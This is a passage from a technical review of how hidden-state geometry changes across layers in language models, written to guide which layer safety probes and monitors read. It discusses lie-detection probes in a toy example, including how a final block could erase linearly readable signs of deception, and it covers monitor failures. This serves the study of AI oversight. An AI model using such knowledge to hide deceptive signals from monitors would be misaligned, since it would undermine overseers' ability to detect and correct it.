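Abrahao measured how much hidden states differ in 14 ordinary pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models read Wikipedia text in sequences of 512 tokens. Abrahao sorted the hidden states by the token that actually came next, kept the tokens that occurred at least 50 times, and grouped those tokens into ten categories by clustering their class means. The total variance then splits exactly into three sums:

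Σ n_c σ_c² + Σ n_c ‖μ_c − m_k‖² + Σ N_k ‖m_k − μ_G‖²

Here n_c is the number of hidden states whose next token is c, and μ_c and σ_c² are their mean and variance. Token c belongs to category k, which has N_k hidden states with mean m_k, and μ_G is the overall mean. The first sum is the spread among states with the same next token, which Abrahao attributes to context. The second comes from differences between tokens in the same category (token identity), and the third from differences between categories.

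As a one-dimensional example, suppose the hidden states are −4 and 4 before "cat", −2 and 6 before "dog", −6 and 2 before "ran", and −4 and 4 before "sat". The token means are 0, 2, −2 and 0, and the category means are 1 for animals and −1 for verbs. Every state is 4 from its token's mean, every token mean is 1 from its category's mean, and both category means are 1 from the overall mean of 0. The total variance is therefore 4² + 1² + 1² = 18, of which 16, or 89%, lies within tokens.

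Real models come out much the same:

| Model | Distinct next tokens | Within token | Token identity | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 559 | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 559 | 91.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 559 | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B, more text | 24,403 | 87.4% | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 525 | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 525 | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
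| Qwen2.5-3B | 503 | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

In every model except GPT-2 XL, whose category means lie almost on a line, the within-token share was 79% to 91%, the token-identity share was 4% to 13%, and the category share was 4% to 12%. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size. Full collapse would reduce the within-token share to zero, so these models are far from it.

Abrahao measured these shares at "layer L-1", which is most likely the layer before the last (layer 31 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B, or 97% depth). The paper does not define the term, and it could mean the last block if the count starts at zero. But a robustness check repeats part of the analysis "at the final layer" as a different place. Abrahao gives no three-way split for the final layer.

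The within-token share also includes a good deal of information about the output. "Paris" may come next after both "The capital of France is" and "Last summer she flew to", but after the second phrase a model should also give some probability to Rome, Tokyo and many other places. The two hidden states have to differ because the predictions differ. So although the 88.5% figure rules out collapse to one point per next token, some of the within-token variance still reflects what the model predicts.

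Abrahao also tracked the split during training. In Pythia, the category share jumped between steps 32 and 64, peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps, and fell to between 5% and 7%. It then rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of six model sizes. OLMo-2-1B, an open model from another developer, followed a similar path. Its share fell from 20.1% early on to 8.3%, rose to 12.4%, and ended the main training run at 10.8%. These results suggest that real models, unlike the toy models in *Structure Before Collapse*, do not steadily lose their coarse structure. The comparison is loose, though, because Abrahao's categories group next tokens, while the toy languages' categories describe inputs.

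### Why the average angle is not evidence

Neural collapse spreads C class means out so that the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1). Abrahao shows that the average cosine over all pairs equals this value for any C vectors that are equally long after their mean is subtracted, so the average can't be used to test for neural collapse.

Centred vectors add up to zero. For C vectors of length 1, the squared length of the sum is C plus C(C − 1) times the average cosine between them, so the average cosine must be −1/(C − 1).

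Different arrangements of vectors can have the same average pairwise cosine. For example, if two vectors are at (1, 0) and two are at (−1, 0), two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of −1, so the average is −1/3. The corners of a regular tetrahedron have the same average, although the first four vectors form just two clumps. Abrahao's earlier version reported an average of about −0.10 for ten categories, close to the ideal of −0.111, as a sign of collapse. Random groupings of the same tokens did as well or better.

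The spread of the cosines is more informative because it is zero for the tetrahedron and large for the two clumps. Wu and Papyan found that this spread increased with scale in their models, so the geometry moved away from the symmetric arrangement.

### The information floor

Abrahao argues that next-token prediction itself prevents collapse, because a linear unembedding can make different predictions only from different hidden states. For two tokens, there is a proof of how different the states must be. Let u be the difference between the tokens' unembedding vectors and q the probability of the first token given that one of the two comes next, with an average of q̄ over contexts. Let I be the information that the context provides about which of the two it will be. The variance D of the hidden states then satisfies

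D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / ‖u‖²

The proof has three steps. If the context is informative, q must have a variance of at least q̄(1 − q̄)I. The sigmoid that turns the logit gap into q has a slope of at most 1/4, so the gap must have at least 16 times the variance of q. The gap depends on the hidden state only through u, so the hidden states must have a variance of at least the gap's variance divided by ‖u‖².

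With the "door" and "window" vectors from before, u is (0, 2) and ‖u‖² is 4. Suppose half the contexts favour "door" by nine to one and the other half favour "window" by the same odds. Then q̄ is 0.5, I is 0.37 nats and the floor is 0.37. The hidden states (s, 1.1) and (s, −1.1) have a variance of 1.21, well above the floor.

Abrahao checked the logit-gap version of the lower bound on 286 token pairs in four models, and it held for every pair. The median variance was 21 times the bound, so the bound is too loose to give a good estimate of a model's variance. For more than two tokens the bound is only a conjecture, and for categories of about 500 tokens Abrahao expects its constant to be 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker.

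The floor also does not explain the large within-token share. Comparing categories, Abrahao found larger differences between token means where context mattered more for choosing the token, in all 16 combinations of model and grouping. The same was true at the final layer in three of four models. But those differences make up only the token identity share, 4% to 13% of the variance, and the within-token variance showed no such relationship. Abrahao describes the within-token variance as stored context, which is plausible, but neither the proof nor the correlations establish what it contains.

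### Middle layers are organised for prediction too

The geometry claim matters for choosing a layer only if the objective's influence is limited to the end of the network. Xu, in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (May 2026), tested this on seven Pythia models and three from other families. For each layer, Xu compared the distances between hidden states with the subspace the unembedding reads and with random subspaces of the same size. Middle layers matched the unembedding's subspace better than chance, by 9 to 24 standard deviations at the peak.

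In small models, with hidden states of at most 1,024 numbers, distances in the late layers gradually stopped matching the output during training, even as the training loss kept improving. In models with at least 2,048 numbers, they continued to match. Xu traced the mismatch to a few dominant directions that had moved away from those the unembedding uses. Removing these directions restored the match, so the predictive structure was still present. The small-model result contradicts the idea that the last layers are simply where the training objective dominates, since distances there should then match the output best.

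The middle-layer result calls for some caution because Xu rewrote the paper in November 2026, and the new main text covers only the final hidden state and no longer includes it. Other measurements are consistent with the result. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) reads predictions from every layer of eight models. At layer 1, the token the model eventually chose already ranked first in 28% to 33% of cases, and in the top five about twice as often.

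In the last layers of the same eight models, the updates that blocks add to the residual stream grew by up to a factor of ten, and in most of the models they concentrated on fewer directions. The part of the hidden state that carries the prediction also turned towards the unembedding. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a related change in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The angle between two hidden states had no correlation with how much their next-token predictions differed in early layers, but a clear positive correlation in later layers.

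The lengths of the late hidden states carried information about the token and its context that did not directly affect how similar the predictions were. The final normalisation removes these lengths, so neither the unembedding nor a probe trained on the normalised state can use them.

The claim that the final layer's geometry "mostly reflects the training objective" is therefore too strong. The objective does shape that layer, and in the larger models above, the angles follow the predictions more closely there than in early layers. But the next token leaves most of the variance near the end of the network unexplained. The objective also shapes the middle layers, so its influence is not a reason to prefer layer 20 to layer 31.

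### Post-training changes the final layer again

Almost all of these measurements come from base models, which have learned only to predict text. Monitors usually run on assistants, which have also been post-trained. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked the final-layer state at the last token through both pretraining and post-training.

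One of their measures was the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions the hidden states use. It is the exponential of the entropy of the directions' shares of the variance. Four directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. During pretraining of OLMo and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, the effective rank fell quickly, then rose for a long period, and finally fell again as variance concentrated in the dominant directions. Performance on practical tasks improved markedly in that last phase.

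The effect of post-training on the rank depended on the method. Training on example replies, or on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, raised the rank. This training improved results on data similar to the training data but made the models less robust on other data. Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check lowered the rank and made the models' outputs less varied.

An assistant's variance shares may therefore differ from those of its base model and from those of other assistants built from the same base. Abrahao lists instruction-tuned models among the cases still to be measured. A particular property may still be readable when the effective rank is lower, depending on whether it lies along one of the directions that shrank.

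### Leftover variance is not the same as useful content

Over 80% of the variance in the last layers remains within tokens, but it could come from the topic, the writing style, the position in the text or the rest of the predicted distribution, rather than from anything useful to a safety monitor. None of the measurements above used labels for deception, harmful intent or errors in reasoning, so they can't show whether the last layers contain such information.

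The amount of variance along a direction is a poor guide to its importance. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, altered the final hidden state of ten models along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but moved the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. This is because likely next tokens, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the", differ a lot along these directions, while the vocabulary as a whole hardly differs. A method that ranks directions by size can therefore underrate directions that matter for next-token prediction, the task the model was trained on, and can also miss a faint signal of deception.

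Abrahao reports a detector that flagged unusual documents by measuring how far their hidden states were from the category means. It reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97, but only about 500 common tokens had a precomputed distance, and every other token received a default value. The detector scored well because the unusual documents contained more of those other tokens. When Abrahao scored only the common tokens, the AUROC fell to between 0.36 and 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

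## What the training signal and information theory imply for each layer

A hidden state can help predict the next token and supply information to later tokens through attention. In a standard transformer, the final hidden state does only the first, which is a reason to expect it to contain less information that a safety monitor could use. That reason is weakened by the fact that the final state also retains whatever earlier layers added and later layers did not remove.

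### Which computations read each state

In a 32-layer model given the prompt "The capital of France is", the last block's attention at "is" reads the layer-31 states of every token in the prompt. No block comes after it, so no later position reads the layer-32 state at "France". Only the unembedding reads that state, to score the tokens that could follow "France". When the model generates text, later positions receive the token it picks, which is a single vocabulary item, but not the layer-32 state, which is a vector of several thousand numbers.

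Training follows the same routes backwards. Let J_j be the cross-entropy loss for the token after position j, and let J be the sum of these losses over the text. The gradient of J with respect to a hidden state lists how much J would change if each number in that state rose slightly, and training adjusts the weights to move the state the opposite way. For the state at position i after layer ℓ of L,

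∂J/∂h_i(ℓ) = ∂J_i/∂h_i(ℓ) + Σ_{j>i} ∂J_j/∂h_i(ℓ), if ℓ < L

∂J/∂h_i(L) = ∂J_i/∂h_i(L)

The sum over later positions appears only if some later attention layer can read the state. The state after layer 16 of 32 has 16 such layers ahead of it, the state after layer 31 has one, and the final state has none.

*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) gives Uᵀ(p − x) as the gradient at a state that the unembedding reads directly. Here U is the unembedding, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and x is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. With the earlier vectors for "door" (1, 1) and "window" (1, −1), suppose the model gives each a probability of 0.5 and the text continues with "door". The gradient is then −0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1) = (0, −1), so training raises the second coordinate. Tokens after that one don't enter the calculation. The signal is also compressed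 when it reaches the final state, because p − x has one entry per vocabulary token and the hidden state is far smaller. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) concludes that this compression severely distorts the gradient.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so their gradient adds up the effect of the computation at each position i on the loss at each position j ≥ i. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) arranges these terms in a matrix. The diagonal terms (i = j) train each position to predict its own next token, and the off-diagonal terms (i < j) train it to help later positions predict theirs.

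Hidden states contain information about later tokens, and Wu and colleagues consider two explanations. With pre-caching, the model computes features for later use even though they don't help predict the next token. With breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later. To distinguish the two, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models, in which no gradient flows from a loss to the hidden states at earlier positions. A myopic model can still read earlier states, but training never shapes those states for later use. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one.

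They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p. It has to output x_n if the switch is 0, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions if the switch is 1. A two-layer transformer can do this easily if it computes sin(10x_n) as soon as x_n arrives, although the output at position n never depends on that value. At p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions uses it (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), but ordinary training still produced models that computed it. Their scaled loss was 0.096 at p = 0.01 and at most 0.016 at the higher values of p. Myopic models had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, compared with 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

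Linear probes on these models also found that the value sin(10x_n) appeared after the first layer and was still readable after the second, immediately before the output, although it had already served its purpose. Many of the earlier inputs were still readable there too. Wu and colleagues describe these as leftovers in the residual stream that only the unembedding removes. This is direct evidence that a final state can contain features its output doesn't need. It is also an easy case for such features to persist, since the model outputs a single number from a state of 128 numbers, which leaves 127 directions that don't affect the output.

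The myopia gap was small in natural language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, while a model with no access to earlier tokens reached only 5.33. Most of the benefit of context therefore came from breadcrumbs. Pre-caching also did very little harm to the ordinary model's next-token predictions. Another model, which took its past states from the frozen ordinary model and could use all its own computation to predict the next token, reached a loss of 3.26, just 0.02 below the ordinary model's.

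The gap grew with scale in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues only fine-tuned ordinary pretrained checkpoints on 64-token sequences, so their experiment is weak evidence of how big the gap would be in a large model trained from scratch on long documents.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on a version of TinyStories, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic training and 2.53 for ordinary training. The gap may be larger partly because they blocked more of the gradient. Wu and colleagues let later losses train the weights that attention uses to read earlier states, but Rofin and colleagues did not. Probes for grammatical features did about equally well on the myopic and ordinary models, so simple syntax doesn't need pre-caching.

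### Features that no later token needs

Rofin and colleagues describe a third way a useless feature can arise. If a feature helps at some positions, the shared weights will also compute it at others, where it may be useless. This can happen even at the final layer, where pre-caching is impossible.

Rofin and colleagues measured all three routes in a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, so the model could ignore them for now. For those squares, the next-token gradient at the same position had no clear effect on how well the model represented them (95% interval −4.7 to 2.7 on their scale). Pre-caching contributed between 0.6 and 3.1, and shared weights between 2.9 and 9.9. Probes could still read the state of these squares, but not as well as the state of squares that mattered for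 the next move, and the difference widened with depth. Rofin and colleagues think the deepest layers are more closely tied to the immediate prediction. This is consistent with the gradient argument. The labels in this setting are exact, but a board game has a far smaller vocabulary than English.

### The practical boundary lies well before the last layer

The gradient formula allows the state after layer 31 of 32 to help later tokens, but trained models seem to make little use of this. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*) skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B at early tokens in maths problems and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the first half had a substantial effect, while skipping one in the second half had barely any, except for a few layers at the very top. The second-half layers still mattered for the prediction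 at the current token, so they appear mainly to refine that prediction.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, reached a similar result with four models of 6 to 7 billion parameters. In the question "What is the capital of Italy?", they replaced the states at "Italy" with states from the same question about France. The models answered "Paris" when the replacement was made before a certain layer, but still answered "Rome" when it was made in roughly the top third of layers. The boundary depended on the task. On questions about capitals, random vectors could replace all earlier tokens' states in the top 30% of layers without loss. In single-digit arithmetic this worked only in the top 10%, and turning off attention in the upper layers reduced accuracy to chance. To find answers in a passage, Mistral-7B needed properly updated states for earlier tokens up to about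 layer 30 of 32.

For a probe that reads tokens in the middle of a prompt, these results favor layers around or before the network's midpoint, where the states still carry information that the model goes on to use. They don't show that the information disappears in deeper layers, since later tokens may stop reading a state that hasn't changed much.

### When something else reads the final state

Many current models are trained with multi-token prediction, which adds outputs for tokens beyond the next one. Teoh lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among them. In the simplest version, one of those compared in *LightMTP* (2026), several linear heads read the same final hidden state and each predicts a different future token. The gradient at that state is the sum of the gradients from all the heads, so it depends on more than the next token.

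The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a more elaborate version. A small extra module combines the main model's final representation at position i with the embedding of token i + 1, then runs a transformer block to predict token i + 2. Through the block's attention, the module's predictions at later positions can also depend on the final state at position i. The final state therefore gets both kinds of training signal that it lacks in a standard transformer, one from predicting token i + 2 and one from predictions at later positions. Developers can discard the module after training, but its effect on the main model's weights remains.

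The extra loss usually has a low weight. MiniMax (2026), a Chinese developer, followed DeepSeek's design in its M2 model, using a weight of 0.3 and lowering it to 0.1 late in pretraining. When MiniMax later added more modules, they performed worse if the main model was frozen than if everything trained together. This suggests that joint training changes the main model's states in ways the modules can use. However, the extra predictions reach only a few tokens ahead, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that such a loss did little to extend the planning horizon of a model trained on an artificial grammar.

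Google's Gemma 4 has a small "drafter" module that speeds up writing by guessing several tokens ahead from the last layer's activations (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). A module like this affects the final state only if its gradient flows back into the main model.

Designs that feed the final hidden state back in as the next position's input, in place of a token, are another exception. Later positions can then attend to everything computed from that state, and if training backpropagates through the loop, later losses shape it just as they shape a middle layer. Looped models, which run the same layers several times before each prediction, are a partial exception. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026), one training loss scores the state after every pass, so each state before the last must both support a prediction and serve as input to the next pass.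 Gradients reached all eight passes in the models that learned when to stop, but only the last four in a model trained with randomly chosen depths. The state after the last pass is used only to produce the output, as in an ordinary transformer.

In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the whole answer, so what happens 500 tokens later can change the size and sign of the gradient at a position's final state. In the basic policy-gradient method, that gradient still acts through the position's own output. It equals A × Uᵀ(p − x), where x now marks the token the model chose and A is how much better the whole answer scored than expected. With A = 1, the "door" example gives (0, −1) as before. With A = −1, it gives (0, 1), which makes "door" less likely. Some training setups add a value head, an extra output that predicts the future reward from the final state. If its gradient flows into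 the model, the final state also receives a separate signal about the future.

### Information that a probe can't use

Training influences what a state contains, but strictly speaking, a layer almost never loses information about the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost surely have different final hidden states at the last token. The states vary smoothly with the model's weights, so two prompts can share a state only for a vanishingly small set of weights, and neither random initialization nor gradient descent produces weights in that set. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, but billions of comparisons in six models found no two prompts with the same state.

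In principle, then, the final state at the last token identifies the whole prompt, including anything in it that a monitor might look for. In practice, the difference between two states may be too small or too tangled for a probe to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. They contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but none that a reader without the key can use. The usable information that X provides about a label Y is

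I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where V is a set of permitted predictors, H_V(Y) is the lowest average cross-entropy they can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest they can achieve with it. If V contains every possible predictor, this equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it measures linear readability.

Lie detection is an example of how the two can differ. Let a be 1 if a model's states represent some statement as true and −1 if they represent it as false. Let b be 1 if the model's reply is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". The reply is a lie when a and b differ, which is the exclusive-or of a and b. Suppose all four combinations of a and b are equally common.

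At an early layer the hidden state is (a, b, 0). A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ on the first two coordinates gives the two kinds of lie the scores w₁ − w₂ and −(w₁ − w₂), and the two kinds of honest reply the scores w₁ + w₂ and −(w₁ + w₂). Each pair is symmetric around zero, so a lie outscores an honest reply exactly half the time (counting ties as half), and the AUROC is 0.5 for any choice of weights.

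The feed-forward part of a middle layer then computes c = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a) − 1, which is 1 for a lie and −1 for an honest reply, and adds it as the third coordinate. A probe with weights (0, 0, 3) gives every lie a 0.95 probability of being a lie and every honest reply 0.05. The layer adds no new information, because a and b already determined c.

Only b affects the next token, so the last block can remove a and c without changing the output. If it subtracts c, the state is (a, b, 0) again and linear probes fail, although a nonlinear probe could recompute c. If it also subtracts a, the state is (0, b, 0). Half of the "Yes" replies and half of the "No" replies are lies, so every possible probe now scores 0.5.

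| Layer | Hidden state | Information about lying | Usable by a linear probe | Best linear AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (a, b, 0) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| Middle | (a, b, c) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| Final, c removed | (a, b, 0) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| Final, a and c removed | (0, b, 0) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.5 |

The last row requires weights that cancel *a* exactly, the kind of coincidence Nikolaou and colleagues rule out for trained models. A real block might leave 0.1% of *a*, which is still readable if other variation in that direction is smaller.

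The last block doesn't have to remove anything either. If the unembedding has zero weights for the first and third coordinates, they affect the output only through normalisation. Dividing (a, b, c) by its root mean square leaves b at ±1, while doing the same to (0, b, 0) raises b to ±1.73, which makes the prediction more confident. Training could therefore favour removing unused features, but larger unembedding weights would also make the prediction more confident. We can't tell from theory alone whether a real final layer resembles the second row of the table or the last two.

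### Why one position can gain information

Under the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, processing can't add information about a label. There are two reasons why this doesn't imply that a probe can only do worse at deeper layers, although people sometimes cite the theorem for that conclusion.

The theorem applies to all positions taken together. Let H(ℓ) be the hidden states at layer ℓ for every token in the prompt. Each layer computes H(ℓ+1) from H(ℓ) alone, so for any label Y,

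I(Y; H(ℓ+1)) ≤ I(Y; H(ℓ))

This rule doesn't apply to the hidden state at a single position, because attention also uses the states at other positions to compute it. If prompts of the form "The capital of … is" mention France or Italy equally often, the state at "is" goes from zero bits of information about the country to one, while the total across all positions stays at one bit. A probe at the last token can therefore gain information with depth, up to the attention step of the last block. The feed-forward step that follows works on each position separately, so it can't bring in information from other positions.

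The theorem also concerns Shannon information, whereas usable information can increase without new input, as it did in the middle layer of the lie example. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't contradict the theorem, because processing only makes existing information easier to use.

Someone with a copy of the model and unlimited computing power could recompute every activation from the text, so the activations would give them no additional information. The case for reading activations therefore depends entirely on how efficiently and reliably a monitor can extract what it needs from them.

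### The final state and the full logits

A probe on the normalised final state has a close relative, a monitor that reads the model's full list of next-token probabilities. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, show when the two have the same information. For any two tokens v and w with unembedding vectors u_v and u_w,

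ln p_v − ln p_w = (u_v − u_w)·h

In log space, the softmax subtracts the same constant from every logit, so the constant cancels when one token's log-probability is subtracted from another's. Each pair of tokens gives one linear equation for h. If the differences between unembedding vectors span all the dimensions of h, the equations have a single solution.

Let "door" and "window" have the same vectors as before, let "cat" have (−1, 0), and let h be (2, 1.1). The logits for "door", "window" and "cat" are then 3.1, 0.9 and −2. The "door" logit minus the "window" logit is 2.2, which equals 2h₂, so h₂ = 1.1. The "door" logit minus the "cat" logit is 5.1, which equals 2h₁ + h₂, so h₁ = 2. Any linear probe on h is therefore also a weighted sum of log-probabilities plus a constant.

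Real models nearly meet the condition. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) collected logits for many random prompts and counted the independent directions in them. In five of six open models, the count matched the width of the hidden state to within one. The sixth, GPT-2 Small, had 757 directions for a width of 768. So in most models, the unembedding doesn't remove unused features as it did in Wu and colleagues' toy task. Whatever remains in the normalised final state changes some logits, perhaps only those of very unlikely tokens.

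The equivalence holds only if the monitor has enough accurate log-probabilities. An interface that returns the top 20 gives 19 equations for thousands of unknowns, and a monitor that reads only the finished text has just the selected tokens.

Nazir and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct hidden prompts from Llama 2 Chat's log-probabilities, compressed to about the size of the final state. It reproduced 24% of unseen prompts word for word from the log-probabilities for a single token, and 51% from those for 64 successive tokens. So the final states at the start of a reply contain much more information than the next token, although extracting it took a trained language model rather than a linear probe.

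## Depth sweeps for general knowledge, reasoning and errors

A depth sweep runs the same test on every layer of a model and compares the scores. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used one to question the habit of using the last layer to represent a text. They tested Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token; BERT, a transformer trained to fill in masked words; Mamba, which has no attention; and versions of Llama 3 adapted for embeddings. An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors.

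They scored the layers on 32 tasks from a standard embedding benchmark, including classifying texts, grouping similar texts and reranking candidate texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Part of this gain would be expected even if all layers were equally good, because the last layer's score is compared with the highest of a dozen or more noisy scores.

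The pattern does hold in other models, however. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 32 tasks on larger models and found that scores peaked between 25% and 75% depth, where they were 10% to 20% higher than in the early and late layers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 brain-imaging studies, also supports a middle-layer advantage.

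### Does compression explain the advantage?

Skean and colleagues explain the advantage by compression. They measure compression by how evenly the total squared length of one prompt's hidden states is spread across directions, using the same kind of entropy that underlies the effective rank. This entropy is low when a few directions dominate. In Pythia it dips in the middle layers, with a larger dip in larger models. Skean and colleagues suggest that these layers discard noise and keep what matters. They attribute the dip to training on next-token prediction, because a vision model that predicts the next patch of an image had a similar dip and was also most accurate at mid-depth. In four vision transformers trained in other ways, accuracy rose until the last layers.

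BERT is a problem for this explanation, because its intermediate layers also beat its last layer even though its entropy stays high throughout. Another problem is that the dip in entropy comes mostly from a single token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the start-of-text marker's hidden state grows to a thousand or more times its usual length. Suppose that state has length 1,000 and the other 100 tokens have states of length 1. The marker then contributes 1,000,000 of the total squared length of 1,000,100, so one direction holds at least 99.99% of the total and the entropy is close to zero, whatever the other 100 states contain.

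Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause in Llama 3 8B. When they removed the first block's feed-forward output at the marker, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. They still attribute the good embedding scores to compression, but this experiment only shows what causes the low entropy.

### What embedding tasks show about reasoning

Embedding tasks test whether a layer makes the topic or tone of a text easy to use, and none of them requires a model to follow an argument. Grouping and reranking also depend on distances between vectors, so a few dominant directions in the last layer can lower its score even if a probe could learn to ignore them. The 2% to 16% gain is therefore good evidence about general meaning but weak evidence about reasoning.

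Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested something closer to reasoning, using multiple-choice questions that included a set on school science. Linear probes on the science questions peaked between 25% and 75% depth and then declined. They also read the model's own answers at each layer with the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an earlier hidden state as if it were the last. In the larger models, these answers barely improved until 40% to 60% depth and then improved sharply towards the end. The logit lens is biased towards late layers because the unembedding is fitted to the last one. The two results are still compatible, because information that helps to answer a question can be readable at mid-depth before the model has turned it into a choice of token.

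*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) offers more direct evidence from worked solutions by Qwen2.5-7B. After the first 20% of a solution, a score based on the geometry of the hidden states at layer 21 of 28 (75% depth) predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.55 and 0.44 for two measures of the model's uncertainty about its next tokens. Because the comparison uses hidden states from only one layer, it doesn't show that the last layer would do worse.

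### Reading text, working with concepts, choosing words

A popular account divides the network into three stages. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) gives a version for multilingual models, in which early layers convert text from the input language into a shared concept space, middle layers process the concepts, and late layers convert the result into the output language. If this is right, a monitor for reasoning should read from the middle layers.

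Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens. If a prompt asks for the German translation of the French word "fleur", the lens might show the English "flower" ranked first halfway through the network, with the German "Blume" overtaking it only near the end. According to *LangFIR* (2026), a 2024 study by Wendler and colleagues found that Llama 2's middle layers were close to English and its later layers shifted to the target language. *LinguaMap* (2026) reports that in Qwen-3-32B, the target language gained probability only after layer 55 of 64. In Bloom, the hidden states of sentences with the same meaning in different languages had a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 in the middle layers, but the similarity between English and Arabic fell to 0.36 in the late layers. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) found that candidate words in different languages separated only in the top third of a 24-layer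 model.

The logit lens can mislead when an earlier layer arranges information differently from the last. For example, if the unembedding vectors are (1, 1) for "door" and (1, −1) for "window", a middle state of (−1.1, 2) scores 0.9 for "door" and −3.1 for "window", so the lens predicts "door". If later layers swap the two coordinates, the final state is (2, −1.1), which scores 0.9 for "door" and 3.1 for "window", and the model writes "window". A tuned lens corrects for this by learning, for each layer, a linear map plus an offset that predicts the final state. But because it learns to predict the final state, it may make a middle layer look more like the output than it is.

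Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested how much the choice of tool matters, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. On the same hidden states, the raw logit lens gave much more weight to English than the tuned lens did. A third method, which matches each new hidden state to one language's cluster of states, also favored the language of the task and showed languages mixing at earlier layers. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that none of these tools directly reveals a single internal language.

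Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, challenge the idea that middle layers drop the input language. They passed 400,000 sentences, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, through the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B and averaged the hidden states of each sentence. At layers 1, 8 and 16, at least 98% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. They also trained a classifier at each layer to recognise about 200 languages. The F-score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 at the first layer and 0.88 to 0.90 at the others.

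This result covers one small model, but it fits with findings on a larger one. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) found that linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 of 32 onward. Martins and Dunn acknowledge that these results don't refute the idea of shared concepts. Two sentences can have nearly parallel hidden states because they share a meaning, while a small difference between the states still marks the language.

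The late layers also do more than choose words. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) had a language model label the concepts it found in two models as related to the input, the output or both. Purely output-related concepts stayed near 0% at every layer, while the share related to both increased towards the end. The three stages describe what dominates at each depth, which is a poor guide to what a trained probe can find there.

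### A late drop that depends on the probe

Readability sometimes falls sharply at the last layer. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares two models with the same 28-layer architecture: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant, and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason step by step. It runs both on 1,000 artificial logic problems that chain one to five steps, such as "Rex is a dog, every dog is a mammal, every mammal is an animal".

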